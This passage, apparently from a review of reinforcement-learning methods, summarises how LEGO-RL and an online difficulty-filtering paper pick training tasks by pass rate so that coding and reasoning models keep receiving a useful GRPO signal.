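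*LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, compared four pools of 951 tasks each: the easier half of a chosen difficulty range, the harder half, the whole range, and a random sample of unscreened tasks. It concludes that screening matters because it keeps enough tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Random selection is a weaker baseline here than in fine-tuning, since a random pool can contain many tasks that give GRPO no gradient.

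*LEGO-RL* also found that a fixed pool gradually becomes less informative, because the model learns to solve tasks it used to fail. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with this by measuring pass rates during training, using attempts from the current model. It compares a balanced filter, which might keep problems with pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8, with a skewed one that removes only the easy or only the hard problems. Measuring during training keeps the scores current, but each pass rate still comes from only a few attempts.
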